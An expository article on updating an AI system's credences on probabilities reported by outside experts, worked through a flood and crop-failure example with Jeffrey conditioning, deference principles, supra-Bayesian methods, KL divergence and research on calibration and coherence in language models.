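# Updating an AI system's beliefs on probabilities supplied by outside experts

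## Background: probabilities, updating and the beliefs of a trained model

An AI system that forecasts or plans uses probabilities, some of which come from outside experts. Suppose a flood-warning system puts the chance that a river will flood this year at 10%, and a hydrologist who has studied the river says 30%. The hydrologist supplies only the figure, without the measurements or reasoning behind it. The system now needs new probabilities for the flood and for whatever depends on it, such as crop failure on the flood plain.

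People face the same problem when they read a weather forecast. *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* (Roussos, 2020) starts from someone who opens a weather app and finds, to their complete surprise, a forecast of a 30% chance that a hurricane will hit London on Thursday. Many of us would adopt the number. It is less obvious why this would be right, because the 30% is a fact about the app as well as a claim about the weather. With an AI system, it can also be hard to identify the system's own probability.

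### The flood example

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. *Bayesian Epistemology*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a speaker who is fairly sure of living until the next conference but less sure that the talk will go well. A credence can be written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

Let F stand for a flood this year and C for crop failure. The system starts with a credence of 0.10 in F, written P(F) = 0.10. It expects the crop to fail with probability 0.80 if there is a flood and 0.20 if there is none. Those three numbers fix everything in this table:

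| | Crop fails (C) | Crop survives (not-C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood (F) | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| No flood (not-F) | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

Each of the four inner cells holds a joint probability, the probability that two things are both true. The joint probability of flood and crop failure is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. Adding down the first column gives P(C) = 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26. A conditional probability is a cell's share of its row or column total. P(C|F), the probability of C given F, is 0.08/0.10 = 0.80, and P(F|C) is 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31.

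The hydrologist's 0.30 should replace the 0.10 in the table, but that change breaks the sums, so other entries have to change too. The rules of probability do not determine which ones. For example, the extra 0.20 could all go into the cell for floods that spare the crop and come out of the cell for dry years with a good harvest. The table would then add up, but the system would unreasonably expect three times the flood risk with no added danger to the crop. The best-known remedy is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule, which keeps the conditional probabilities as they were.

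### Evidence and scoring

Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability. A credence of 0.10 is odds of 1 to 9, and 0.30 is odds of 3 to 7. The natural logarithms of these odds, called log-odds, are −2.20 and −0.85.

The standard rule for learning is conditioning, in which a system that learns something for certain adopts its earlier probabilities conditional on that thing. If it learns that the crop has failed, it drops the "crop survives" column and rescales what remains, so its credence in a flood rises from 0.10 (the prior) to 0.31 (the posterior). Odds make the rule easy to follow. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there was a flood than if there was none, here 0.80/0.20 = 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 4 gives posterior odds of 4/9, or a probability of 0.31 again. On the log-odds scale, the multiplication becomes addition: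 −2.20 + 1.39 = −0.81.

To reach exactly 0.30, the system would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of (3/7)/(1/9), about 3.9, which is slightly weaker evidence than a failed crop. But the system's actual evidence is that a hydrologist said "30%". Its strength depends on how likely the hydrologist is to say that in years with a flood and in years without one.

Calibration is one of the two main ways forecasters judge probabilities after the event. It compares them with frequencies, so of 100 cases rated at 0.30, about 30 should come true. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) uses a more general definition, under which the predictions for a set of events should add up to the number that happen. Ten flood predictions of 0.30 should then be followed by three floods, and so should five of 0.10 together with five of 0.50. Calibration does not show whether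 a forecaster can tell which rivers will flood. A forecaster who assigns every river the regional average can be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing which town to evacuate.

The log loss of a single prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. If the river floods, the hydrologist's forecast of 0.30 has a loss of 1.20 and the system's forecast of 0.10 has a loss of 2.30. If it does not flood, the losses are 0.36 and 0.11. One year therefore cannot show whose forecast was better. Over many similar cases, forecasters get the lowest average loss by stating the true frequency, which is one reason developers train models on log loss.

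### Where a trained model's credence might be

The flood system has so far been a table. A trained model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns inputs into outputs. Several things about it could be taken for a credence in F.

The simplest example of a trained model's beliefs is the output of a classifier. A network trained on past river data, with each year marked as flood or no flood, returns a number between 0 and 1 for a new year. Training on log loss gives a reason to read that number as a probability. But a flood classifier gives no probabilities for crops, and its outputs need not be consistent with those of a separate crop classifier.

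A language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If it is asked whether the river will flood, the probability it gives to "Yes" is a candidate for its credence that the river will flood. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, doubt that this works, because tokens are not propositions. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the same thing, so perhaps their probabilities should be added together. Even then, the totals for yes and no will not sum to 1, since some probability goes to irrelevant words such as "triangle". Rescaling the totals to sum to 1 would discard "probably" and "unlikely", which do express an attitude to the flood. Rewording the question can also change the probabilities.

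The probabilities also depend on temperature, a user setting that sharpens or flattens the model's distribution over tokens. If "Yes" and "No" were the only options and "Yes" had probability 0.10 at temperature 1, it would have 0.25 at temperature 2 and 0.012 at temperature 0.5. Asking the question a hundred times and counting the yeses does not remove this dependence, because the counts follow the same distribution. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, as the least arbitrary choice. That seems a sensible convention, but it does not answer the objection about tokens.

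A third candidate is the number the model states when someone asks for one. That number depends partly on chance, because the model samples its words from a probability distribution. Stated numbers can also differ greatly from token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, a 2026 audit of language models, found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token-probability confidence on the same questions. Researchers have not agreed on which of the two is better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) offers a reason: the result can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers are identical. It can also depend on language. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), the two were about equally well calibrated on a multiple-choice test in English, but in African languages the stated numbers had a calibration error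 of 0.561, against 0.429 for token probabilities.

The last candidate is the credence that would make sense of the model's choices. If a bet gains r points when the river floods and loses one point when it does not, a model with credence p has an expected gain of pr − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models bets of this kind with r set to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A system that had really adopted the hydrologist's probability of 0.30 would accept the bet at r = 4 and refuse it at r = 2. At its old credence of 0.10, it would refuse both. This inference assumes that the system cares only about expected points, but a refusal might just reflect caution.

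Smolin and Wilder give a model 16 prompts about each case, some asking for probabilities and some for decisions. They test whether a single hidden number can predict the responses, rather than treating any one answer as the belief. For highly capable models, it predicts them well. Their paper and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) both find only small gaps between the probabilities the strongest models state and those they act on.

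Whether any of this amounts to belief in the human sense is a separate dispute. Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences as real mental states, but call the evidence inconclusive. A model can be updated on an expert's probability without settling that dispute, but it must be clear which quantity the update is meant to change, because a model that now states 0.30 may still bet as if the probability were 0.10.

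### No table inside

Probabilities are coherent when they could all come from one joint table, which gives a probability for every combination of the propositions being true or false. The table needs four cells for two propositions and more than a billion for thirty. The flood system is coherent by construction, but a neural network is not guaranteed to be. A language model, for example, computes each answer from its input text rather than looking it up in such a table.

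In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested whether models' probabilities are coherent by asking for the probability that a label applied to a text and, separately, the probability that it did not. The two should sum to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with downloadable weights, the sum was off by 0.293 on average when the researchers used token probabilities and by 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities. In 196 of 480 pairs, the token probabilities amounted to a "no" to both the statement and its negation. Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text, did better but was still off by 0.064.

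A bettor can, in principle, make a guaranteed profit from a system whose probabilities are incoherent. Suppose a system would pay 0.30 for a ticket that pays 1 if the river floods, and 0.80 for a ticket that pays 1 if it does not. A bettor can sell it both tickets for 1.10 and will pay out exactly 1.00 whether or not the river floods. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about stock returns and computed the largest guaranteed profit a bettor could make against their answers. The profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for the most coherent model to 0.199 for the least. Andrews and Sarkar also point out that coherence does not guarantee sensible forecasts, because a forecaster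 who is certain of one absurd outcome is perfectly coherent.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that the probabilities models gave in separate conversations often broke the basic rules of probability, while stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue. In the flood case, a language model might therefore accept the hydrologist's 30% in one conversation and still give the old figure for crop failure in the next.

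### Reports, frequencies and labels

The hydrologist's 0.30 is a report, an expert's stated probability. Two other things can look just like it.

A supplied probability may be a measured frequency. Höltgen discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation. Other doctors might have grouped patients differently and got another number, so a frequency involves judgement too. But a measured frequency comes with a count, which a bare report lacks. Three floods in 10 comparable years and 300 in 1,000 both give 0.30. If the next year also has a flood, the first rises to 4/11, or 0.36, and the second only to 0.301. When a hydrologist says only "30%", we can't tell which of these it resembles. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) builds its test prompts around this contrast.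 Some prompts describe observed outcomes. Others give only a source's probability, and some of these add that the source relied on observations but doesn't give their number or results.

An expert's probability can also be confused with a training label, which records what happened as 1 for a flood or 0 for no flood. A developer can still enter an expert's 0.30 as the training target. Log loss is then lowest when the model outputs 0.30, just as it would be if the model had trained on many identical years, 30% of which had floods. The training step therefore treats the expert's opinion as a frequency and doesn't record whose opinion it was.

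Reporting a probability is itself an event, separate from the event the probability concerns. Roussos therefore gives "the app says 30%" a different symbol from the hurricane. Likewise, the flood system can be certain that the hydrologist said 0.30 but quite unsure whether 0.30 is a good estimate.

### History

The methods come partly from philosophy and partly from decision analysis. Jeffrey set out his rule in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), for experiences that shift probabilities without making anything certain, and Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, worked out some of its mathematics. In decision analysis, Robert Winkler's *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968) considered a decision maker who knows little, consults several experts and must combine their opinions. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, offered what the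 paper calls the first theory of the problem wholly consistent with the Bayesian view, in which the expert's opinion is evidence to condition on. A sequel, *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), proved that with one calibrated expert and a continuous quantity, the decision maker should multiply the expert's distribution by their own prior. Roussos traces the name for this approach, "supra-Bayesian", to Keeney and Raiffa in 1976. Simon French studied in 1980 how a real person might carry it out. According to *Introduction and Overview of Structured Expert Judgement*, French distinguished three problems in 1985, namely the expert problem, in which one decision maker takes advice, the group decision problem, in which the members must decide together, and the "textbook" problem, in which experts give opinions for later users nobody has yet identified. The flood case is an expert problem. Genest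 and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, critically reviewed the field and included an annotated bibliography. Robert Jacobs's *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (1995) brought the supra-Bayesian method and the weighted averaging of opinions to readers in machine learning.

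## Choosing how to treat the reported number

The designer must first decide how the flood system, whose credence in a flood is 0.10, should treat the hydrologist's 0.30. One option is to fix the system's credence at 0.30 and use Jeffrey conditioning to update the probability of crop failure, which rises from 0.26 to 0.38. Another is to treat the hydrologist's statement as evidence. The result then depends on how much more likely the hydrologist is to say "30%" when a flood is coming than when it is not. If the statement is twice as likely, the system's credence rises to 0.18. If it is six times as likely, the credence rises to 0.40, which is higher than the hydrologist's own figure. The third option is to average the two credences, which gives 0.20 with equal weights.

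Treating the reported number as a fixed probability requires the least information. The system needs a reason to trust the source and the probabilities of crop failure with and without a flood, which it already has. To use the report as evidence, the system needs a model of the hydrologist that gives the probability of this statement with and without a flood. To average the reported number with its own, the system needs weights and some justification for them. Averaging also assumes that the system's own 0.10 is informative, which is doubtful if it was a default setting that nobody checked.

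### Deference as a standing policy

Philosophers usually write deference into the prior. The standard principle is

P(A | the expert says x) = x, for every x the expert might say.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) gives the example of a local weather forecaster. Given that the forecaster's probability for rain is 60%, Elga's is 60% too. An agent with such a prior reaches the expert's number simply by conditioning on the report. So this kind of deference is a special case of treating the report as evidence, with likelihoods that happen to lead to the expert's figure.

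The principle also restricts what the system can believe before the report arrives. Suppose the hydrologist will report either 30% or 5%, and the system would adopt whichever number is reported. Its present credence must then be the average of the two, weighted by the probability it gives each report. A credence of 0.10 requires the system to give "30%" a probability of 0.20 and "5%" a probability of 0.80, since 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.10. If the system were sure that the hydrologist would report 30%, its credence should already be 0.30.

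Elga points out that full deference involves trusting both the expert's information and the expert's judgment, and either can be at fault. A forecaster may be drunk despite having excellent data, or may not know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. In the second case, you should adopt the probability the forecaster would give after learning about the seeding. Elga calls an advisor whom you treat this way a "guru". Likewise, if the flood system has a gauge reading that the hydrologist has not seen, it should ask for the hydrologist's probability given that reading. Elga thinks even this much deference is rarely right, because if a trusted forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, you would conclude that the forecaster was crazy.

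The principle has a local version, about the expert's probability for one proposition, and a global version, about the expert's entire probability function. In *Local and Global Deference*, Gallow proves that the two versions differ only for one odd family of experts. The possible situations for such an expert form a ring, and in each situation the expert gives half their credence to that situation and half to the next one in the ring. Gallow concludes that philosophers can use either version.

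### The case for a constraint

Roussos wants advice that a real policymaker could follow when a trustworthy expert speaks, and argues that neither the supra-Bayesian method nor deference written into the prior provides it. Roussos objects that the supra-Bayesian method is too demanding for the agent, needs priors for propositions the agent has never considered, relies on ignorant priors, and is insensitive to the number reported. Roussos proposes taking "the expert said 30%" out of the model and treating the report as a constraint that the new credences must satisfy. A suitable updating rule then determines the remaining credences.

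The system may need an enormous number of probabilities. A hydrologist who reports whole percentages can give 101 different reports, and the system needs the probability of each one given a flood and given no flood. With ten experts whose reports may depend on one another, there are about 10^20 combinations of reports. Bayesians can reply that a rational agent needs only to end up with the right credences, just as people catch balls without doing trigonometry. Roussos accepts this as a way of interpreting behaviour, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what to do, such as the designer of a flood system. A better answer is to make simplifying assumptions. A model of the hydrologist with two or three adjustable numbers can generate all 202 probabilities, though the designer then has to defend the model.

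The complaint about ignorant priors is that they can pull the result too far from an expert's estimate. The likelihood ratio that raises one system's probability from 0.10 to 0.30 raises another's from 0.02 to only 0.07. If the 0.02 was a guess, there seems little reason to let it lower the result so much when a hydrologist has given a considered opinion. The supra-Bayesian can answer that a system which knows its prior is a guess should use different likelihoods. It can directly estimate the probability of a flood given that this expert says "30%". If that probability is 0.30, a system starting at 0.02 needs a likelihood ratio of 21. But some priors rest on evidence, and a system that has seen the gauge would lose information if it simply replaced its own number with the expert's.

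Roussos also objects that the supra-Bayesian posterior isn't a function of the number reported. The number only identifies which statement the expert made, and the method doesn't guarantee that the new credence will be close to it. Roussos fairly presents the Bayesian reply that the system should respond to the whole event, including who gave the figure, how they gave it and in what context. Perhaps the hydrologist always doubles the risk to be safe, or a faulty data feed has turned 3.0% into 30%. A system that imposes 0.30 as a constraint will miss both problems unless something else checks the report first.

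The system can do that checking with a model of the source. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one answers as if by tossing a coin. Suppose the flood system gives a stranger a 0.50 chance of being reliable, and the stranger says flatly that the river will flood. The system's credence in a flood rises from 0.10 to 0.25, and its credence that the stranger is reliable falls from 0.50 to 0.17. Collins and colleagues found in experiments that people also lower their trust in a source that makes an unexpected claim. A system with a bad prior may therefore lower its trust in a good hydrologist whose forecast is unexpected but accurate.

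Roussos limits the constraint proposal to reports that raise no suspicion about the expert, and it seems reasonable for those. But a deployed system needs at least a crude model of the source to recognise such reports. The proposal therefore works best as a second stage, after a first stage, supra-Bayesian in spirit, that uses this model to check for grounds for suspicion.

Roussos also objects that writing deference into the prior arbitrarily singles out reports of unconditional probabilities. Experts also report conditional probabilities, expected values and comparisons, such as that a flood is more likely than a drought. This objection is weaker against the global version of the principle. If the system would adopt the hydrologist's entire probability function, whatever it turned out to be, it follows mathematically that the system also defers to the hydrologist's conditional probabilities.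 But the system then needs a prior over entire probability functions, which brings back the workload problem. The constraint view covers all these kinds of report, but it has no unique updating rule for a bare comparison. Roussos accepts that the result is then a large set of permissible credences rather than a single answer.

The other complaint is that the principle gives no answer when experts disagree. If one hydrologist says 30% and another says 60%, the system cannot adopt both numbers, and if it defers to each in turn, it ends up with whichever it heard last. Supra-Bayesians reply that the system should condition on both reports together, which requires a view of how far the two experts share data and methods. This complaint is no reason to prefer constraints, which have the same defect. Roussos acknowledges this, and can handle only compatible reports, such as "above 0.5" and "below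 0.6".

Treating the number as a constraint and treating it as evidence are also closer mathematically than the dispute suggests. Suppose we add to the flood system's model a proposition that has probability 0.27 if there is a flood and 0.07 if there is not. Conditioning on it raises the credence in a flood from 0.10 to exactly 0.30, as the constraint does. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, extends a result of Diaconis and Zabell on when such a reconstruction is possible. A set of possible posteriors can be reconstructed this way exactly when they and the prior satisfy a general form of the reflection principle, the idea that people should defer to their own future credences. If 0.30 and 0.05 are the only credences the system could end up with, the prior has to be a weighted average of them. A system that adopts whatever number it receives may violate this condition. Even if it meets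 the condition, and so behaves as if it had conditioned on something, that doesn't show that anyone had good grounds for the 0.27 and the 0.07.

### When other news upsets deference

A system that defers to an expert may stop deferring after it learns something else. Suppose the system's credence in a flood is 0.10 and the hydrologist will say either "30%" or "5%". Under the deference principle, "30%" is then 3.86 times as probable if a flood is coming as if one isn't. A blurred satellite image now raises the system's credence to 0.20. The system updates by Jeffrey conditioning, which leaves that ratio unchanged. If the hydrologist then says "30%", the odds become 1/4 × 3.86, or 0.96, and the credence becomes 0.49 rather than the 0.30 that deference requires. *Jeffrey conditionalization, the principal principle, the desire as belief thesis* (Nissan-Rozen, 2013) shows this for David Lewis's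 principal principle, which demands the same kind of deference to objective chances.

0.49 is reasonable if the hydrologist had not seen the image, because the system has then combined two pieces of evidence. If the hydrologist had already used the image, the system has counted it twice. In that case the image should also have changed what the system expected the hydrologist to say, so Jeffrey conditioning on flood and no flood was the wrong update.

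A bolder claim, argued for in 2023, concerns news that leaves the credence in question unchanged. A patient, Chloe, defers to her doctor, Bert, who puts the probability that she carries a harmful BRCA1 mutation at 0.025. Her probability of breast cancer given the mutation is 0.3, until she reads in a genetics journal that the odds of cancer for carriers are 3 to 1 and raises it to 0.75. She does this by Adams conditioning, which changes a conditional probability without changing the probability of the condition, here the mutation. She is also certain that Bert already knew what the journal reported. Gallow, following Lewis, calls evidence "admissible" if you should go on deferring after you learn it, and the journal's finding looks like a clear example. According to the argument, Chloe nevertheless cannot go on satisfying the deference principle, and the same holds for any report other than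 0 or 1.

The proof uses Bayes' theorem. Let G be the mutation, D the cancer and E the proposition that Bert says 0.025. The odds of G given E are the prior odds of G multiplied by P(E|G)/P(E|not-G). Adams conditioning changes neither the prior odds nor P(E|not-G), so deference survives only if P(E|G) stays the same too. That probability is a weighted average:

P(E|G) = P(D|G) × P(E|G and D) + P(not-D|G) × P(E|G and not-D).

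The journal changes the weights from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.75 and 0.25. According to the proof, P(E|G) must therefore change, so deference must fail.

That last step doesn't always follow, because changing the weights changes an average only if the two quantities being averaged differ. If Bert is just as likely to say 0.025 to carriers who will develop cancer as to carriers who won't, P(E|G) stays the same and Chloe can go on deferring. But if he says it with probability 0.4 to carriers who will develop cancer and 0.2 to those who won't, perhaps because both his estimate and the course of the disease depend on family history, then P(E|G) rises from 0.26 to 0.35, and Chloe's credence in the mutation given Bert's report rises from 0.025 to 0.033. So the conflict arises only if what Bert says is related to which carriers fall ill, in which case Chloe has learned something from the journal about Bert's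 report as well as about the disease.

The conflict can arise only for reports Chloe has not yet heard. If she has already conditioned on Bert's report, she is certain that he made it, so P(E|G) is 1 before and after she reads the journal, and her credence in the mutation stays at 0.025.

The constraint view is the solution to the conflict recommended in the 2023 argument. Chloe fixes her credence in the mutation at 0.025, and the journal does not change it. If her probability of cancer without the mutation is 0.1, her overall probability of cancer rises from 0.105 to 0.116. These numbers are sensible, but she would get the same ones by conditioning on Bert's report first, provided the report bears on cancer only through the mutation. The constraint view avoids the conflict by leaving out the proposition that Bert made the report, and without that proposition Chloe cannot ask whether the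 journal bears on what Bert said. I therefore count the result as at most weak support for the constraint view.

### Propositions the system has never represented

Experts often talk about things their listeners have never considered. In Roussos's example, an app reports a 30% chance of a hurricane to Londoners, few of whom have a prior for a hurricane, let alone for such a report. A supra-Bayesian can build the missing prior after hearing the report by asking what it would have been reasonable to expect, but this is hard to do honestly once the number is known. A listener with a general policy of deference can adopt the 0.30 for the hurricane but, as Roussos points out, still can't work out the new risk to a car parked outside, having had no probability of damage given a hurricane.

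Roussos's treatment has four steps. The agent adds the new proposition, extends the old credences to the larger set of possibilities, imposes the reported number, and then adjusts everything else as far as the old credences allow. The extension follows a rule from the philosopher Richard Bradley that keeps the old possibilities in their old proportions. Suppose you thought Thursday would bring either rain or sunshine, at 0.5 each, and you now regard a hurricane as a third alternative. Once the hurricane has 0.30, the remaining 0.70 splits evenly, so rain and sunshine get 0.35 each.

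The method gives a unique answer here because the new possibility excludes the old ones. Often, though, a new possibility is compatible with the old ones. Suppose the hydrologist reports a 5% chance that a landslide will block the river upstream, and the flood system has no proposition about landslides. "Flood" and "no flood" already cover every case, so each must be split into cases with and without a landslide. The report sets the probability of a landslide at 0.05, but the probability of a flood given a landslide could still be anything from 0 to 1. Jeffrey conditioning cannot determine it, because the system has no earlier probabilities conditional on a landslide to preserve.

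The practical remedy is to ask the hydrologist how likely a flood would be after a landslide. Suppose the answer is 0.60. The system must still decide what its earlier 0.10 probability of flooding covered. If it covered every cause, known or not, it stays at 0.10. If it described a river without landslides, the new total is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 0.125. Bradley's rule gives 0.10, but 0.125 seems better if the system's data came from years without landslides.

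A language model will rarely look unaware in this way, since it can produce a probability for almost any sentence. That number may have little basis, so a designer should not conclude from it alone that the model has a prior worth preserving.

The table matches common situations to treatments.

| Situation | Treatment | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| One trusted expert who knows everything relevant that the system knows | Fixed probability | A check on the source, and conditional probabilities for the consequences |
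| A trusted expert who lacks some of the system's information | Ask for the expert's probability given that information, or treat the report as evidence | A way to consult the expert, or a model of the expert |
| A source of doubtful or unknown reliability | Evidence | A model of the source that allows for error |
| Several experts who disagree | Evidence if the system can model how their reports are related, otherwise averaging | Probabilities for combinations of reports, or weights |
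| A proposition the system has never represented | Add it and fix the reported number | Further conditional probabilities from the expert |

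## Imposing a fixed probability with Jeffrey conditioning

A designer who accepts the hydrologist's 30% without adjustment still has to make the system's other beliefs consistent with it. Jeffrey conditioning does this in four steps.

### The four steps

The system first needs a partition, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. The expert's report usually determines the partition. A report of "30% for a flood" divides the possibilities into flood and no flood, while separate figures for a minor flood, a major flood and no flood would give a partition with three possibilities.

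The members of the partition then get new probabilities, which must sum to 1. If P stands for the old probabilities and Q for the new ones, then Q(F) = 0.30 and Q(not-F) = 0.70.

Next, the system leaves every probability conditional on a member of the partition unchanged. The probability of crop failure is still 0.80 given a flood and 0.20 given no flood. Jeffrey calls this condition rigidity. In the chapter *Decision*, he explains that the word comes from the study of mechanisms, where engineers often treat rods and wheels as if they could not bend. The assumption holds only within limits, and whether it holds here depends on why the hydrologist says 30%.

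Finally, the system recomputes everything else. By the law of total probability, the new probability of any proposition X is the sum of Q(X|A_i)Q(A_i) over the members A_i of the partition. Rigidity allows us to replace Q(X|A_i) with P(X|A_i), which gives Jeffrey's formula:

Q(X) = Σ P(X|A_i) Q(A_i).

Miranda and Van Camp (2023), in *A Study of Jeffrey's Rule With Imprecise Probability Models*, give this derivation and note that the new partition probabilities and rigidity together determine a unique distribution. For crop failure, Q(C) = 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.38, up from 0.26. The full table becomes:

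| | Crop fails (C) | Crop survives (not-C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood (F) | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| No flood (not-F) | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The update triples both cells in the flood row and multiplies both cells in the other row by 7/9. A proposition that is equally probable with and without a flood keeps its old probability.

The calculation of Q(C) does not use the old credence of 0.10. As Jeffrey points out in *Decision*, the formula works even for someone who had no earlier probabilities for the partition, provided they had the conditional probabilities. A flood system that had never assigned a probability to a flood could therefore still use the hydrologist's number.

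Rigidity keeps conditional probabilities fixed in one direction only. The probability of crop failure given a flood stays at 0.80, but the probability of a flood given crop failure rises from 0.31 to 0.63 (0.24/0.38). A system that stores both numbers separately must update the second one to keep its beliefs coherent.

A partition can also be too fine. If the system used the four inner cells of the table as its partition, rigidity would hold automatically, since each cell specifies whether there is a flood and whether the crop fails. But the system would then need four new probabilities, and the hydrologist has supplied only one. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey describes using the finest partition as starting over from scratch.

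### Learning without certainty

Jeffrey devised the rule for uncertain observations. In the best-known example, someone looks at a cloth by candlelight and might come away with a credence of 0.6 that it is green and 0.4 that it is blue. The observer cannot condition on "the cloth is green" because that is still uncertain. The philosopher C. I. Lewis had held that probable beliefs must rest on beliefs that are certain. Bogen (2013) writes in *Notes to Theory and Observation in Science* that Jeffrey showed how to do what Lewis thought impossible.

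Jeffrey uses an example from Diaconis and Zabell to show that an experience can justify a change in belief even if you cannot say what you learned from it. This answers the objection that the observer is certain of how the cloth looked. You are about to hear a recording of either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud reading Shakespeare, and you think the two about equally likely. When the voice begins, your credence in Gielgud rises to about 0.9. Something definite in the sound justified the change, but you could not describe it in a sentence, or recognise the right description if somebody else wrote it. You can still revise other beliefs. Your credence that the reader loved Vivien Leigh was high given Olivier and low given Gielgud. Hearing the voice changes neither of these conditional credences, so your overall credence that the reader loved her falls.

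Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one member of the partition gets probability 1. The other terms in the formula are then zero, leaving Q(X) = P(X|A_i). For example, Q(C) was 1 when the system learned that the crop had failed and raised its credence in a flood to 0.31.

The system can be certain that the hydrologist said "30%", whereas a glimpse by candlelight gives no such certainty. Jeffrey's original reason for not conditioning therefore doesn't apply to an expert's report. The reason to use his rule here is practical, since the system may lack a good model of the hydrologist.

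### The smallest change

Jeffrey's rule also gives the smallest change that brings the probability of a flood to 0.30, if we measure change by KL divergence. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. For each cell w of the table, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then average the results using the new probabilities:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(w) ln[Q(w)/P(w)].

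Each cell belongs to one member of the partition, so Q(w) = Q(A_i)Q(w|A_i), and the same goes for P. The logarithm turns these products into sums, and the divergence splits into two parts:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(A_i) ln[Q(A_i)/P(A_i)] + Σ Q(A_i) KL(Q(·|A_i)‖P(·|A_i)).

The first part depends only on the partition's old and new probabilities, so the expert's report fixes it. In the flood example it is 0.30 ln 3 + 0.70 ln(7/9), or about 0.154, whatever the new probabilities for the crop are. The second part is an average of the divergences within the rows. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the conditional probabilities given each possible member of the partition stay the same. Jeffrey's rule keeps them the same, so no other distribution with Q(F) = 0.30 is as close to the old one.

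The unreasonable table moves the extra 0.20 from dry years with a good harvest to floods that spare the crop. The first part of its divergence is again 0.154, but the second is 0.205, for a total of 0.358.

Wagner (2013), in *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization*, credits May with deriving Jeffrey's rule this way in 1976. *Lüders' and quantum Jeffrey's rules as entropic projections* (2014) instead credits Williams with the first such derivation of both ordinary conditioning and Jeffrey's rule. Yu (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence*, cites the same property when adapting the rule to neural networks.

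Jeffrey denies that this result justifies the rule. The rule is correct if rigidity holds and unjustified otherwise, and we cannot determine whether rigidity holds from a theorem about closeness. In his view, the theorem shows only that KL divergence is an adequate measure of closeness.

Other measures of change support Jeffrey's caution. One is total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) states that Jeffrey's rule minimises this distance too. But the unreasonable table above also minimises it. Both tables are 0.20 from the original, and no table can be closer, because the probability of a flood has to move by 0.20. "Change as little as possible" therefore leads to Jeffrey's rule only with a suitable measure of change.

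Wagner calls the agreement between Jeffrey's rule and minimal change "simply a fluke". The argument concerns evidence that sets only lower limits on the new probabilities. Suppose one of three dams is faulty, each with probability 1/3, and an inspector's garbled message is equally likely to mean "dam 1 or 2" or "dam 2 or 3". If each reading only rules out the dam it omits, averaging the two results gives dams 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. A system that minimises KL divergence only has to give each pair a probability of at least 0.50. The old probabilities already give each pair 2/3, so the system leaves them unchanged.

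The example is a good reason not to rely on minimal change for every kind of report. But "fluke" seems too strong a word for its agreement with Jeffrey's rule. KL divergence splits into one term for the probabilities of the partition and another for the conditional probabilities within each cell, so when a report fixes only the partition's probabilities, the conditional probabilities can stay where they were. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) describes minimising KL divergence as a generalisation of Jeffrey's rule, and warns that it can give highly counterintuitive results where Jeffrey's rule does not apply.

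### Final probabilities and likelihoods

The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed another way to use uncertain evidence. His method takes two likelihoods, the probability of the evidence if there is a flood and its probability if there isn't. The system multiplies its prior odds of a flood by the ratio of the first to the second, as in ordinary conditioning. Jeffrey's rule instead takes the probability the system should end up with.

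Confusing the two can move the system's credences in the wrong direction. Suppose the hydrologist's probability of a flood is 0.30, three times the system's prior of 0.10, and a programmer enters it as likelihoods of 0.3 for a flood and 0.7 for no flood. The prior odds of 1/9 become 1/9 × 3/7 = 1/21, and the credence in a flood falls from 0.10 to about 0.045. The probability of crop failure falls too, from 0.26 to 0.23.

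The next table shows what the flood system, starting at 0.10, would believe after receiving various numbers.

| Number received | Credence if it is a final probability | Credence if it is a likelihood, with the rest going to "no flood" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

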